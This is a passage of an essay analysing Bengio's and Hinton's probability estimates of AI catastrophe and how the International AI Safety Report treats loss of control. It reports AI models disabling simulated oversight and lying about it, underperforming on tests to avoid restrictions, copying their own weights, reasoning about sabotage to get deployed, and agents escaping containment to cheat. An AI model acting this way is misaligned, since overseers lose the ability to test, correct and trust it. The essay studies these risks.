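The formula treats B and C as independent, but they overlap. A person who orders an AI to attack a country might also make it autonomous and hard to switch off, and the same easy access makes both events more likely. With P<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>C</sub> both at 0.5, the chance of at least one is 0.75 if they are unrelated but only 0.5 if they always happen together. Complete overlap would therefore lower the total from 18.75 to 12.5 percent. The overlap has a modest effect compared with the inputs, as the following illustrative values show.

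| Inputs | A | B | C | B or C | D | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 19% |
| High | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 54% |

A thoughtful person in 2023 could have defended either the low or the high inputs, and the resulting risks differ by a factor of more than 140. Two people who disagreed about AI risk could use the formula to find which step they disagreed about, but not to settle the argument.

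It also helps to explain Bengio's remedies. With the high inputs, completely solving the technical problem of misalignment, so that P<sub>C</sub> is zero, lowers the risk only from 54 to 50 percent, because malicious people remain and one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bengio therefore wanted to limit who could use unsafe superhuman systems. He remarked that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This is roughly right if each person with access adds a small, independent chance of disaster. In the middle row, the chance that nobody causes B or C is 0.25. With a thousandth as many people, it is the thousandth root of 0.25, or about 0.9986. The risk of catastrophe then drops from 18.75 percent to about 0.035 percent, a factor of about 540. But this assumes that the people who keep access are no more dangerous than those who lose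 it. That assumption is weak, because those who keep access would probably include armies and large companies, which have strong reasons to take risks.

Bengio also advised readers who were unsure of their probabilities, or who were combining a group's answers, to calculate the risk for each set of answers before averaging. If one person gives 0.7 for the arrival of the technology, for its use against humanity and for the failure of defences, and another gives 0.3 for each, their totals are 34.3 and 2.7 percent, which average to 18.5 percent. If they average their answers first, each probability becomes 0.5 and the total is only 12.5 percent. The results differ because the same person gives the higher probability at every step. A group whose average answer to each question was 50 percent could therefore have correctly calculated a risk close to Bengio's 20 percent.

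All these totals describe a world in which people do nothing new about the danger. If Anyone Builds It objects to single p(doom) figures partly because they lump together people who think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe and people who think it can but won't. The FAQ avoids this problem by stating its assumption, but the ABC figure does not, at least as it has circulated since.

### How an AI might turn on people

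Bengio had given an account of how B and C could happen in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (22 May 2023), the essay on which Hinton commented. It defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. It argues that brains are biological machines, so machines with human-level intelligence are possible, and that a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, for much the same reasons Hinton gives. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so the essay concludes that a superintelligent system with goals is possible too, and that it could do catastrophic harm unless its goals reliably included human well-being.

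Bengio concludes only that a rogue AI could be built. He concedes that this does not mean anyone will build one, and most of the essay is about how someone might.

In the simplest scenario, a person causes the catastrophe on purpose. Rage, hatred and psychosis already lead some people to kill, but one person rarely has the means to kill millions. Building a nuclear bomb takes great wealth and expertise, and each bomb destroys only a city or a region. A capable AI that understands ordinary language might need only an instruction. Bengio doubted the safeguards of the time, since users had found ways around ChatGPT's rules within months of its release. Someone had also set up a program called Chaos-GPT, as a joke, and told it to destroy humanity. It was far too weak to do any harm, but Bengio asked what such a program might do in five or ten years.

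An AI could also become dangerous through its subgoals. Bengio's example is an AI asked to fix climate change that designs a virus to kill much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and nobody told it clearly enough what counts as harm. Even companies and armies that wanted nobody hurt would have reason to give their systems more autonomy, because it might help them win a market or a cyberwar. On The New Yorker Radio Hour, Bengio pointed to Auto-GPT, a then-recent tool that let ChatGPT pursue a user's goal by creating its own subgoals. The tool made him doubt that a system that only answered questions would stay that way.

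A related danger is "wireheading", in which a system finds a way to get its reward without doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its brain, and keeps pressing until it starves. An AI that found a similar shortcut might prioritise keeping its reward coming over following rules against harming people. Bengio compares this to corporations. Society wants useful goods from them but tells them to maximise profit within the law, and some lobby to change the law.

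In the essay, Bengio suggests that some people might give an AI a will to survive simply because they want to create something like themselves, a temptation familiar from science fiction. By the autumn he was taking this more literally. He told Obsolete that a small minority of people want machines that are smarter than humans and independent of them, so a disaster would not require a technical mistake. He thought working toward such machines should be a crime, as human cloning is.

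Finally, competition could produce a rogue AI that nobody intended. Thousands of developers make small changes to their systems, and others copy whatever works best. Over time this process, like natural selection, favours systems that are more powerful, more autonomous and perhaps better at deceiving people.

Some of these routes are better supported than others. Once superhuman AI is cheap and follows anyone's instructions, deliberate misuse requires only one malicious person among millions, and it is hard to dispute that such a person exists. The case for catastrophic wireheading rests on analogies with addicts and companies, which Bengio offers as aids to intuition. He says little about whether people with their own AI systems could stop a rogue one, so his argument leaves open whether a rogue AI would cause a catastrophe.

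The FAQ fills part of this gap with statement D and the discussion after it. Bengio agrees that a large and varied set of safe systems of similar intelligence would help contain a rogue system. He worries most about a single discovery that, with existing computers and data, produces a system much smarter than all the others. Its owners would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and no comparable system would exist to stop it. If AI improves gradually, defenders have a chance to keep up. A person's estimate for D therefore depends heavily on how sudden they expect progress to be, and Bengio's even odds gave little support to either side of that argument.

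### Why 0.1 percent would have been enough

Bengio told ABC that even a 0.1 percent chance of doom would worry him enough to devote the rest of his life to preventing it. His own estimate was 20 percent, so by that standard his decision to work on prevention would be right even if he had overestimated the risk by a factor of 200.

His reason was the size of the possible harm. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 8 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. In the FAQ he calls this sort of sum a "repugnant harm calculation" but accepts that decisions require it. He also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a disaster is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks people should study the details rather than dismiss it.

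His August essay illustrates the point with two physicists who discussed the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio wants scientists to be as careful as Fermi in what they claim, but he wants decision-makers to act more like Szilard.

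With such a low threshold, a person can also share Bengio's alarm while expecting things to go well. Karina Vold, a philosopher who had signed the May statement on extinction risk, told Mannie (2023) of Global News that it was "much more likely that everything's going to be fine". Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent could say the same, since the chance of avoiding one would be 80 percent. Bengio also told Mannie, "I think humanity can pull it off."

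But 0.1 percent was his threshold for changing one career, and a government can't use it to decide how much to spend or forbid. Cheap precautions are easy to justify with a rough probability, and Bengio defended regulation this way, as a kind of insurance policy. Costly or oppressive measures need a better estimate than his, because they can do great harm themselves. The sceptic in the FAQ gives an example of such harm, suggesting that fear of extinction could lead to a government that watches everyone. Bengio replies that such a government would put its own power first and make worse decisions about AI. By 2025 he was applying a similar argument to society as a whole. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that even a 1 percent chance of extinction was unacceptable.

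In August 2023 he told TIME that he meant to shift his research toward AI safety. He did not think he could bring the risk to zero, but he thought reducing it by a factor of 10 would be worthwhile. A tenfold reduction from his July estimate would leave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, still 20 times the level at which he had said he would devote his life to the problem.

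## Hinton in 2024: his own figure above 50 percent and an averaged one of 10 to 20

On 27 June 2024 METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a Q&A in which Hinton gave two figures for the existential risk from AI. "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%," he said, adding that he did not usually say this because others thought the risk was lower. He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was "sort of 10 to 20%". The higher figure is therefore his independent impression and the lower one his all-things-considered estimate. Bengio had not said which kind of estimate his 20 percent was.

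### What he told METR

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Its co-founder Beth Barnes had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to AXRP's *34* (2024), a podcast interview from the following month. Hinton was franker with this audience than with journalists, perhaps because he was speaking to specialists who already took the danger seriously.

Even so, "more than 50%" could mean 51 or 95 percent, and he named no period. He then said that "we certainly have a good chance of surviving it", but a risk above 50 percent leaves a less than 50 percent chance of escaping it, which few people would call good without qualification. He may have gone back to thinking of the lower figure, or he may have meant that AI would probably take over but that people might live through it, in which case his probability of extinction was lower than his first sentence suggests.

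The higher figure fits his other remarks from those months. In Toronto in October 2023, he said his best guess was that AI would take over. In January 2024 he spoke by video to a University of Chicago course called "Are We Doomed?". Galchen (2024), in *Are We Doomed?*, describes him as cheerful and apparently certain that things would go terribly wrong, and soon. He joked to the students that he had timed his life perfectly, having been born just after the Second World War, and that "now I'm going to die before the end". But at about the same time, Valuetainment was reporting his figure as only 10 percent. His gloomy remarks are consistent with that figure if he was already giving the public a number he had lowered out of respect for other people's opinions.

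Hinton doesn't seem to have repeated the higher figure in public. In later interviews he went back to 10 to 20 percent, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still gave only that range in September 2026, alongside Elon Musk's figure of around 20 percent and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. A reader would naturally take all three as personal opinions. On its page of expert quotations, If Anyone Builds It gives the sentence about "more than 50 percent" as Hinton's personal estimate but leaves out the 10 to 20 percent that followed.

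He has also explained the lower figure differently. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he called 10 to 20 percent "just gut". His reasoning was that people still make these systems and are "pretty ingenious", so with enough research they might find a way to build AI that never wants to harm them. He gave this as his own reason for hope and did not mention averaging. He may have been giving a short answer to a general audience, or the lower figure may by then have become his own view. The METR session is good evidence of what he thought in mid-2024 but weaker evidence of his later views.

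### How an average could come out at 10 to 20 percent

Hinton described no method for combining opinions, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose his own probability is 50 percent, the bottom of the range he gave, and that the people he listens to all say 5 percent, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. The simplest method is a weighted average. If *w* is the share of the weight that he gives to his own opinion, then

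combined probability = *w* × 0.50 + (1 − *w*) × 0.05.

To get 15 percent, the middle of his range, Hinton would have to give his own estimate a weight *w* of 0.10 ÷ 0.45, or about 22 percent. He would get 10 percent by counting his estimate as one of nine with equal weight, and 20 percent by counting it as one of three.

Another common method is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50 percent is odds of 1 and 5 percent is odds of 1/19. The natural logarithms of these odds are 0 and −2.94, and the logarithm for 15 percent is −1.73. Since −1.73 is 59 percent of the way from 0 to −2.94 (1.73 ÷ 2.94), Hinton would be giving 59 percent of the weight to the others' opinions and 41 percent to his own.

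| Combined estimate | Weight on his own view, plain average | Weight on his own view, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 15% | 22% | 41% |
| 20% | 33% | 53% |

Hinton could therefore arrive at his public estimate of 10 to 20 percent either by mostly deferring to others or by giving his own view slightly more weight than everyone else's combined.

The averaging methods differ most when someone gives an extreme answer. In April 2024 LeCun put the risk below 0.01 percent. If Hinton gave LeCun's opinion the same weight as his own, a plain average of 50 and 0.01 percent would be about 25 percent, but averaging their log-odds would give about 1 percent. An estimate of 0.01 percent is a very strong claim, and it has more influence on the result when log-odds are averaged, so one confident sceptic can outweigh a worried colleague. The product of experts, a machine-learning technique that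 Hinton proposed in 1999, has a similar property. It multiplies the probabilities from several models, so one very low probability can nearly rule out an outcome.

Confident pessimists can shift a log-odds average just as much. In the METR session Hinton put the confidence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of halting AI development, at 99.999 percent. The website If Anyone Builds It, for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, corrects him and calls that "an insane degree of confidence". Yudkowsky's stated figure is above 95 percent. With equal weights on Hinton at 50 percent, LeCun at 0.01 percent and Yudkowsky at 99.999 percent, the log-odds average is 68 percent. If Yudkowsky's figure is 95 percent, it drops to 11 percent, while a plain average moves only from 50 to 48. Anyone reproducing Hinton's range would therefore need to know whom he counted, what he thought they believed and how he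 combined their views. "Everybody I know" is also an odd sample, since it includes his friends, former students and fellow campaigners, many of whom may have formed their opinions partly by listening to him.

### Whether he should report the average

Hinton has reason to move his estimate toward that of LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and knows the same technology. If two equally good doctors examine the same scan and one puts the chance of a tumour at 50 percent while the other says 5 percent, at least one has misjudged it, and neither can assume it was the other. Hinton also has particular reasons for modesty, because his 2016 forecast about medical images was badly wrong and his expertise is in how networks learn. His argument for catastrophe depends on what goals very capable systems would have and whether people could stop them, and nobody has a record of successful predictions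 about that.

The comparison with the doctors assumes that both have studied the scan. In December 2024 Hinton said he regretted not worrying about the existential threat sooner, and that most people don't think about such a problem "until it gets close" (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded for the Nobel Prize's website). If many of the low estimates come from people who haven't thought much about the question, he should give those estimates less weight. But in the AI Impacts survey, the respondents who had thought least about the subject had the same median estimate as the rest. This suggests that inattention isn't the main reason the typical researcher's figure is so much lower than his.

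A better objection is that the average hides what he knows. Suppose an official gives equal weight to Hinton's opinion and that of a sceptic who says 5 percent. If Hinton reports his own 50 percent, the official gets 27.5 percent. If he reports 15 percent, the official gets 10 percent, because both Hinton and the official have adjusted toward the sceptics. The official can't correct for this without knowing that 15 percent was already an average. People ask Hinton for a number because they want to know what one of the field's founders makes of the evidence, so he should give the higher figure and add the lower one as his advice on what to believe. He did this for METR, but in most of his other interviews he gave only the average, without saying that it was one.

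His habit of averaging is also somewhat at odds with the advice he gave young researchers in the same Nobel interview. He told them that if an idea seems right to them but differs from what everyone else believes, they shouldn't give it up until they have worked out why it is wrong. "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say," he added. He learned this early. When he was seven, his atheist parents sent him to a Christian school where everyone believed in God, which he thought was obvious nonsense. At about nine, he and his father listened to a radio programme on continental drift, a theory that nearly all geologists then rejected but turned out to be correct. Decades later, most AI researchers told him that neural networks would never work.

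The two attitudes can be reconciled. Hinton's advice is about which ideas to work on, and he admitted that most such ideas turn out to be wrong. A researcher can reasonably spend years on an idea that has a 10 percent chance of being true, because the reward is large if it is and others can pursue the alternatives. A public estimate of danger calls for more caution because it affects people who have no stake in the researcher's hunch. Still, Hinton thinks he was right about neural networks when almost all of computer science disagreed, so one might expect him to give his own judgment more than 22 percent of the weight.

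### Nobel week and the arrival of smarter machines

In his first interview after winning the Nobel Prize, in October 2024, Hinton called the present "a kind of bifurcation point in history" and said people had a few years to find out whether they could deal with the threat of AI taking over (the Nobel Prize's page *Geoffrey Hinton*). Asked in Sweden on 4 December what was still missing for human-level AI, he answered, "Nothing that is crucial." He thought that if developers ran out of training data, AI systems could generate more by reasoning, much as the Go program AlphaGo had learned from games against itself (AI Sweden (2024)).

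Two days later he told the Nobel interviewer that there was a 50 percent chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He said it might take much longer, and that it was just possible it would come a little sooner. He then corrected the range to "between four and 19 years", because he had made the original guess a year earlier. But at a press conference in Stockholm the next day he again said 5 to 20 years, this time for superintelligence, according to rdnewsNOW's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). The Asia Business Daily reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and one of that year's chemistry laureates, agreed with this estimate. Hinton's dates, like Bengio's confidence levels, were round numbers that he did not update every year.

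In the same interview, Hinton said that anybody who says everything will be fine is crazy, and so is anybody who says that AI will inevitably take over.

Hinton's METR figure above 50 percent makes more sense without a time limit, given when he expects smarter-than-human AI. Suppose that such AI has a 65 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, in keeping with what he said in Stockholm, and that extinction requires it. A 10 to 20 percent risk of extinction over those 30 years then means a 15 to 31 percent chance that the machines, if they arrive, kill everyone before the period ends. A risk above 50 percent would need a chance above 77 percent (0.50 ÷ 0.65), including cases where the machines arrive near the end of the period. That is close to the near-certainty he called crazy. Without a time limit, the chance of disaster after such AI arrives would only have to be slightly better than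 even, provided its arrival is nearly sure. Hinton said that leading researchers hardly disagree that it will come eventually, "unless of course we blow ourselves up".

### "Not really, 10% to 20%"

In late December, an interviewer on BBC Radio 4's *Today* asked Hinton whether he had changed his view that there was a one in ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied. When the interviewer suggested that the odds had gone up, Hinton said "If anything" and explained that people had never before faced anything cleverer than themselves. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported both replies but described his answer as an increase from his earlier prediction.

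Other outlets went further and reported that Hinton thought the risk had grown. Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) said he had "upped his previous prediction" to as much as 20 percent, and left out the words "Not really". The Consumers' Association of Penang's *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* reported that he believed the chances were growing. DY365's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns of 10–20% Risk of Human Extinction* (2024) expanded his hesitant "If anything" into a full quotation, "If anything, the odds have increased".

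Hinton answered that his view had not really changed. A real doubling would have been news, since it would have raised the annual risk from about 0.35 to about 0.74 percent. The phrase "if anything" usually gives only the direction of a possible change, so he accepted at most a slight upward lean. He had also given METR the same range six months earlier, so if the move from 10 percent to a range of 10 to 20 was a real increase, it had happened by June.

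He had also been giving the same reason since 2023, when he began asking how a less intelligent thing could control a more intelligent one. He told *Today* that progress had been "very, very fast, much faster than I expected", and some reports treated this as the cause of the supposed increase. But he had said much the same when he left Google, and he was comparing progress with what he had expected before 2023. In March 2023 he already thought that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less.

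Hinton's wording on *Today* supports only the reading that his estimate was about the same as before, possibly a little higher. PauseAI describes his original 10 percent as the chance of extinction "if unregulated", so even an unchanged 10 percent would be a graver estimate if he now meant a forecast that allowed for whatever governments might do. But nothing in the reported exchange shows that he had dropped the condition, and he went on to call for regulation as the only thing that could force big companies to do more safety research.

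"Imagine yourself and a three-year-old," Hinton said in the interview. "We'll be three-year-olds." The comparison conveys the difference in ability well, since a three-year-old can't outwit an adult or even follow most of what the adult is planning. But most three-year-olds are quite safe because the adults around them want them to be, so the comparison illustrates who would be in control and very little about how likely people are to die. Hinton's one example of the weaker party having its way, a baby and its mother, depends on the same goodwill, and he told the Nobel interviewer that even those two differ little in intelligence.

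## The International AI Safety Report under Bengio's chairmanship

Since November 2023 Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on AI risk and has the support of about 30 governments. He also gives his own opinions, as he did when he put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. Each full edition of the report has a section on "loss of control", one of the dangers behind both his estimate and Hinton's, but no edition gives a probability for loss of control or for human extinction.

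### Origin and rules

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries present agreed, along with the European Union and the United Nations, to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was ready about six months later, for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two short updates followed that autumn. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging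 Risks* (2026). The number of contributors grew from 75 for the interim report to 96 for the first full edition and more than 100 for the second. Every edition is about general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task.

Governments have a limited role. Each nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. For the January 2025 edition, the nominators were 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel for the interim and January 2025 editions but is not on the 2026 list. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 nations for that year, the original 30 without the United States. China has taken part throughout.

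The panel advises, but the writers collectively have full discretion over the text, and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio said it was important to him that the British government, which provides much of the staff support, had agreed to their complete independence. The writers may not recommend policies. Bengio also kept company representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others reviewed drafts of the later editions.

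The International AI Safety Report records most disagreement in its main text, with phrases such as "some experts" and references to published work on each side. The interim edition also had an annex called "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus with the panel, and members who still objected to the near-final draft could have their objections printed there. Only Ireland's nominee did. Neither full edition lists such an annex in its contents.

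### Loss of control, edition by edition

In May 2024 the case for worrying about loss of control was mostly theoretical. Bengio and his co-writers expected that any loss of control would come from AI agents (systems that plan and act by themselves), if people felt pressure to hand decisions to them and the methods for shaping their behaviour proved too weak. The writers cited mathematical models of idealised agents, which formalise Hinton's argument about subgoals. In these models, a capable agent given a random goal will usually do better when nobody can interfere with it, so most such agents would avoid being switched off. But the writers noted that developers do not choose goals at random, and they had few observations of real systems to support the models. Chatbots had learned to agree with users regardless of the truth, because users rewarded agreement, and some systems had learned,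 without being told to, to create false beliefs in others. The writers judged that such findings supported the worry only "weakly".

The January 2025 edition turned this loose set of causes into the questions of whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and, if so, whether any will do it. A system might do so because a person instructs it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The edition listed ten relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion, copying itself and knowing when someone is testing it. It set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising systems they trust or cannot understand, because most of the debate is about systems that actively resist.

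The evidence on misalignment came largely from small experiments. In one, researchers trained a system to write summaries using ratings from people who were short of time. Its summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often contained invented quotations. In another, a game-playing system earned a reward for picking up a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a place rather than collect a coin. The International AI Safety Report explained that a more capable system might learn a worse lesson in a similar way, just as a dog scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off only while its owner is home. The report added that the evidence did not yet show how likely this was in AI systems.

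Writing on that edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Later that month, before the edition was published, OpenAI announced early results from a model called o3. Bengio added a signed note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had recently thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the risk assessments were written.

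In the first autumn update, dated October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that the updates were needed because the field moved too fast for one publication a year. They reported that the best systems could now complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a person over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. A few studies had also found that some models recognised when they were being tested and misled the people testing them. In the foreword to the November update, which covered safeguards, Bengio (2025) noted better ways to train safer models and monitor them, but wrote that "significant gaps remain".

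The February 2026 edition had much more evidence to cite. Researchers had told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. One model had copied what it was told were its own weights to a new server. The evidence also included a test of o3, the model Bengio had added to the previous edition at the last minute. During the test, o3's written reasoning raised the question of whether it should "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed".

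Bengio and colleagues cautioned that these results came from laboratories, often from artificial set-ups, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. Bengio and colleagues also added a third condition to the two from 2025, the setting in which people use a system. An agent that can create new servers on a cloud platform has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model. This condition matters for policy because people can limit a system's access and permissions without first solving misalignment.

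### What hardened and what did not

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control means | society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" AI agents | "no clear path to regaining control" | regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" |
| Conditions | pressure to delegate, weak methods of control | abilities, and their use against control | abilities, a tendency to use them, and a setting that allows it |
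| Worst outcome that some experts take seriously | "catastrophic harm to humans" | "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | the same |
| AI at the time | "no significant loss of control risk" | "not capable of undermining human control" | "early signs of relevant capabilities", but too weak |
| Experts' views on likelihood | "implausible", "low-likelihood" or "likely" | "implausible", "modest-likelihood" or "likely to occur" | "implausible", or "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |

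The report's definition of loss of control became more severe, as did its description of the possible consequences. The interim edition's section on loss of control mentions extinction only by quoting the 22-word statement that Hinton and Bengio signed in May 2023, and notes that the statement does not mention loss of control. The first full edition, published eight months later, lists loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign the statement. It also states in its own text that some experts give credence to extinction, wording that the second full edition kept. The assessment of existing systems also changed, from no significant risk to early signs of the relevant abilities.

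The wording on likelihood did not harden in the same way. Between the first two editions, "low" became "modest" for the experts in the middle. The 2026 edition dropped the middle group and changed the plain word "likely" to likely enough to merit attention, which could describe the view of someone who puts loss of control at 2 percent or at 70 percent. The 2026 section also dropped the time frame of "the next several years", which the January 2025 summary had attached to the disagreement. These changes may only be editorial. The new wording was not based on a poll, so it is not evidence that experts became more or less worried.

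The wording also does not show how many experts hold each view. Suppose that in a group of ten experts, seven put the probability at 0.1 percent, two at 10 percent and one at 60 percent. The mean is about 8 percent. If one says 0.1 percent, two say 10 percent and seven say 60 percent, the mean is about 44 percent. The January 2025 sentence, with its three camps, describes both groups equally well.

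### Why there is no percentage

The clearest reason is in the interim edition, which says that researchers have no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control is, and that expert opinion can offer some guidance but "cannot replace research". That rules out borrowing a figure such as the 5 percent median from the AI Impacts survey. The January 2025 edition calls the probability "particularly contested", probably because the evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate. The 2026 edition lists a lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps for future research to fill.

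Omitting a probability of extinction is awkward, because the interim edition's glossary defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the report describes only the severity. The 2026 edition includes numerical forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute, so the writers do not reject such forecasts on principle. But people can soon check a capability forecast against what happens, which they cannot do with a probability of extinction.

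The report's mandate is another reason not to give a single percentage for extinction risk. The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research for governments that disagree about AI, and its advisers disagree even more. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, have both been senior advisers since the January 2025 edition, and Narayanan also advised on the interim edition. Narayanan has argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. He and Hinton could agree on a description of an experiment, but any single percentage would have misrepresented the views of at least one of them.

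Without a figure, governments have to decide for themselves how much attention the risk deserves, and they have decided differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reports that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper supports continued monitoring of the abilities that could contribute to loss of control, but it too leaves open whether safety research will keep pace with them.

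### The evidence dilemma

The full editions describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers rather than giving a probability of extinction. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, while one that waits for proof may have too little time left to respond.

The dilemma is more serious when preparations take longer. Suppose that making advanced systems controllable requires five years of research, and that clear evidence of danger appears two years before the danger itself. A government that waits for the evidence before starting the research will finish three years too late. If the research takes only one year, the government can wait and still finish in time. Bengio and his co-writers thought that waiting might leave too little time if AI advanced extremely fast and systems often hid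 their misalignment. They also told policymakers to weigh the cost of preparing for something that might never happen.

They saw a partial solution in rules that depend on test results. A company could promise to add safeguards once a model shows a certain ability, or a regulator could require evidence of safety before release. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025. These rules need reliable tests, but Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them. These behaviours are early signs of loss of control, and they also make it harder for tests to detect it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every check.

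In July 2026, a UN scientific panel on AI co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa released its own preliminary report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's press release gave the same warning as the International AI Safety Report, that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

### Too negative or too timid

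The objection in the interim edition's annex came from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who found the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future as open, but thought its language could suggest the outlook was "bleak no matter what steps are taken", and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously.

Seoighe's complaint applies more to the report's scope than to its treatment of loss of control. The report deliberately covers risks and leaves out most benefits, so readers meet one danger after another. But the interim edition was mild on loss of control. It called the current risk negligible and pointed out that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. The next edition contains something like a reply to Seoighe, though perhaps not an intended one. It acknowledged that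 uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and insisted that people's choices would decide the outcome.

Seoighe also asked for more on human rights and on AI's effects on education, democracy and public information. The first full edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second dropped all four to concentrate on risks "at the frontier" of AI capabilities, partly because the UN panel would cover wider effects. It still covers jobs, manipulation and dependence on chatbots. In 2023, Margaret Mitchell said that Hinton's warnings about speculative dangers drew attention away from present ones. Anyone who shares that concern has more to object to in the 2026 edition than in the previous one.

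Bengio responds to people who dismiss the speculative dangers by saying that these dangers are becoming less speculative. At the 2026 launch, he said "We can't be in total denial about those risks" and added that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, 2026). That overstates the change a little, since the interim edition had already cited systems that learned to deceive, but the evidence had clearly grown.

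No panel member made the opposite complaint in the annex, that the report is too restrained, though it is easy to argue. If some experts consider human extinction a realistic outcome, a report that recommends nothing and does not say how many of them think so may leave a minister with no reason to act. The best defence of the restraint is that it keeps so many governments involved. China and the United Kingdom would be unlikely to nominate panel members for a document that told them which laws to pass. However, the restraint did not keep the United States involved, and it does real harm if the pessimists are right about how little time remains.

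### What the chairmanship reveals about Bengio

The International AI Safety Report is poor evidence of Bengio's own views. The first two editions state that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", which the 2026 edition changes to "does not necessarily represent". Bengio has to find wording that both Hinton and Narayanan can accept, so if he is more worried than most of the group, the report will sound calmer than he is. Neither its cautious language nor its harsher definition of loss of control therefore shows that his level of worry has changed since 2023.

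Bengio is responsible for the report's text, so he presumably considers it fair to say that informed people can find loss of control implausible and that the evidence does not settle the matter. Both points are consistent with his 20 percent estimate, which would have been much higher or lower if he had thought the evidence conclusive. Chairing the report also exposed him to more opposing opinions than most people in the field hear. That might have changed his all-things-considered estimate, but the report does not show whether it did.

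The parts Bengio signed are more informative. In the 2026 foreword he wrote that working with so many experts "has left me hopeful", referring to progress in understanding the risks, not to the risks themselves. In July, commenting on the UN panel's report, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable.

Bengio was much blunter on 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that in recent months AI agents from leading companies had "escaped their individual containment to cheat on assigned tasks" and had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks". In February the report had described misalignment as an open scientific problem on which researchers were starting to develop "potentially promising directions", whereas Bengio told the Council that the companies "offer no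 convincing technical solutions". The two descriptions are compatible, since a promising direction may be far from a solution. But the February edition covered only evidence published before December 2025, when the worrying behaviour had been seen mainly in laboratories. By September he was describing attacks that agents had carried out.

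## Bengio since 2024: a 1 percent threshold in place of an estimate

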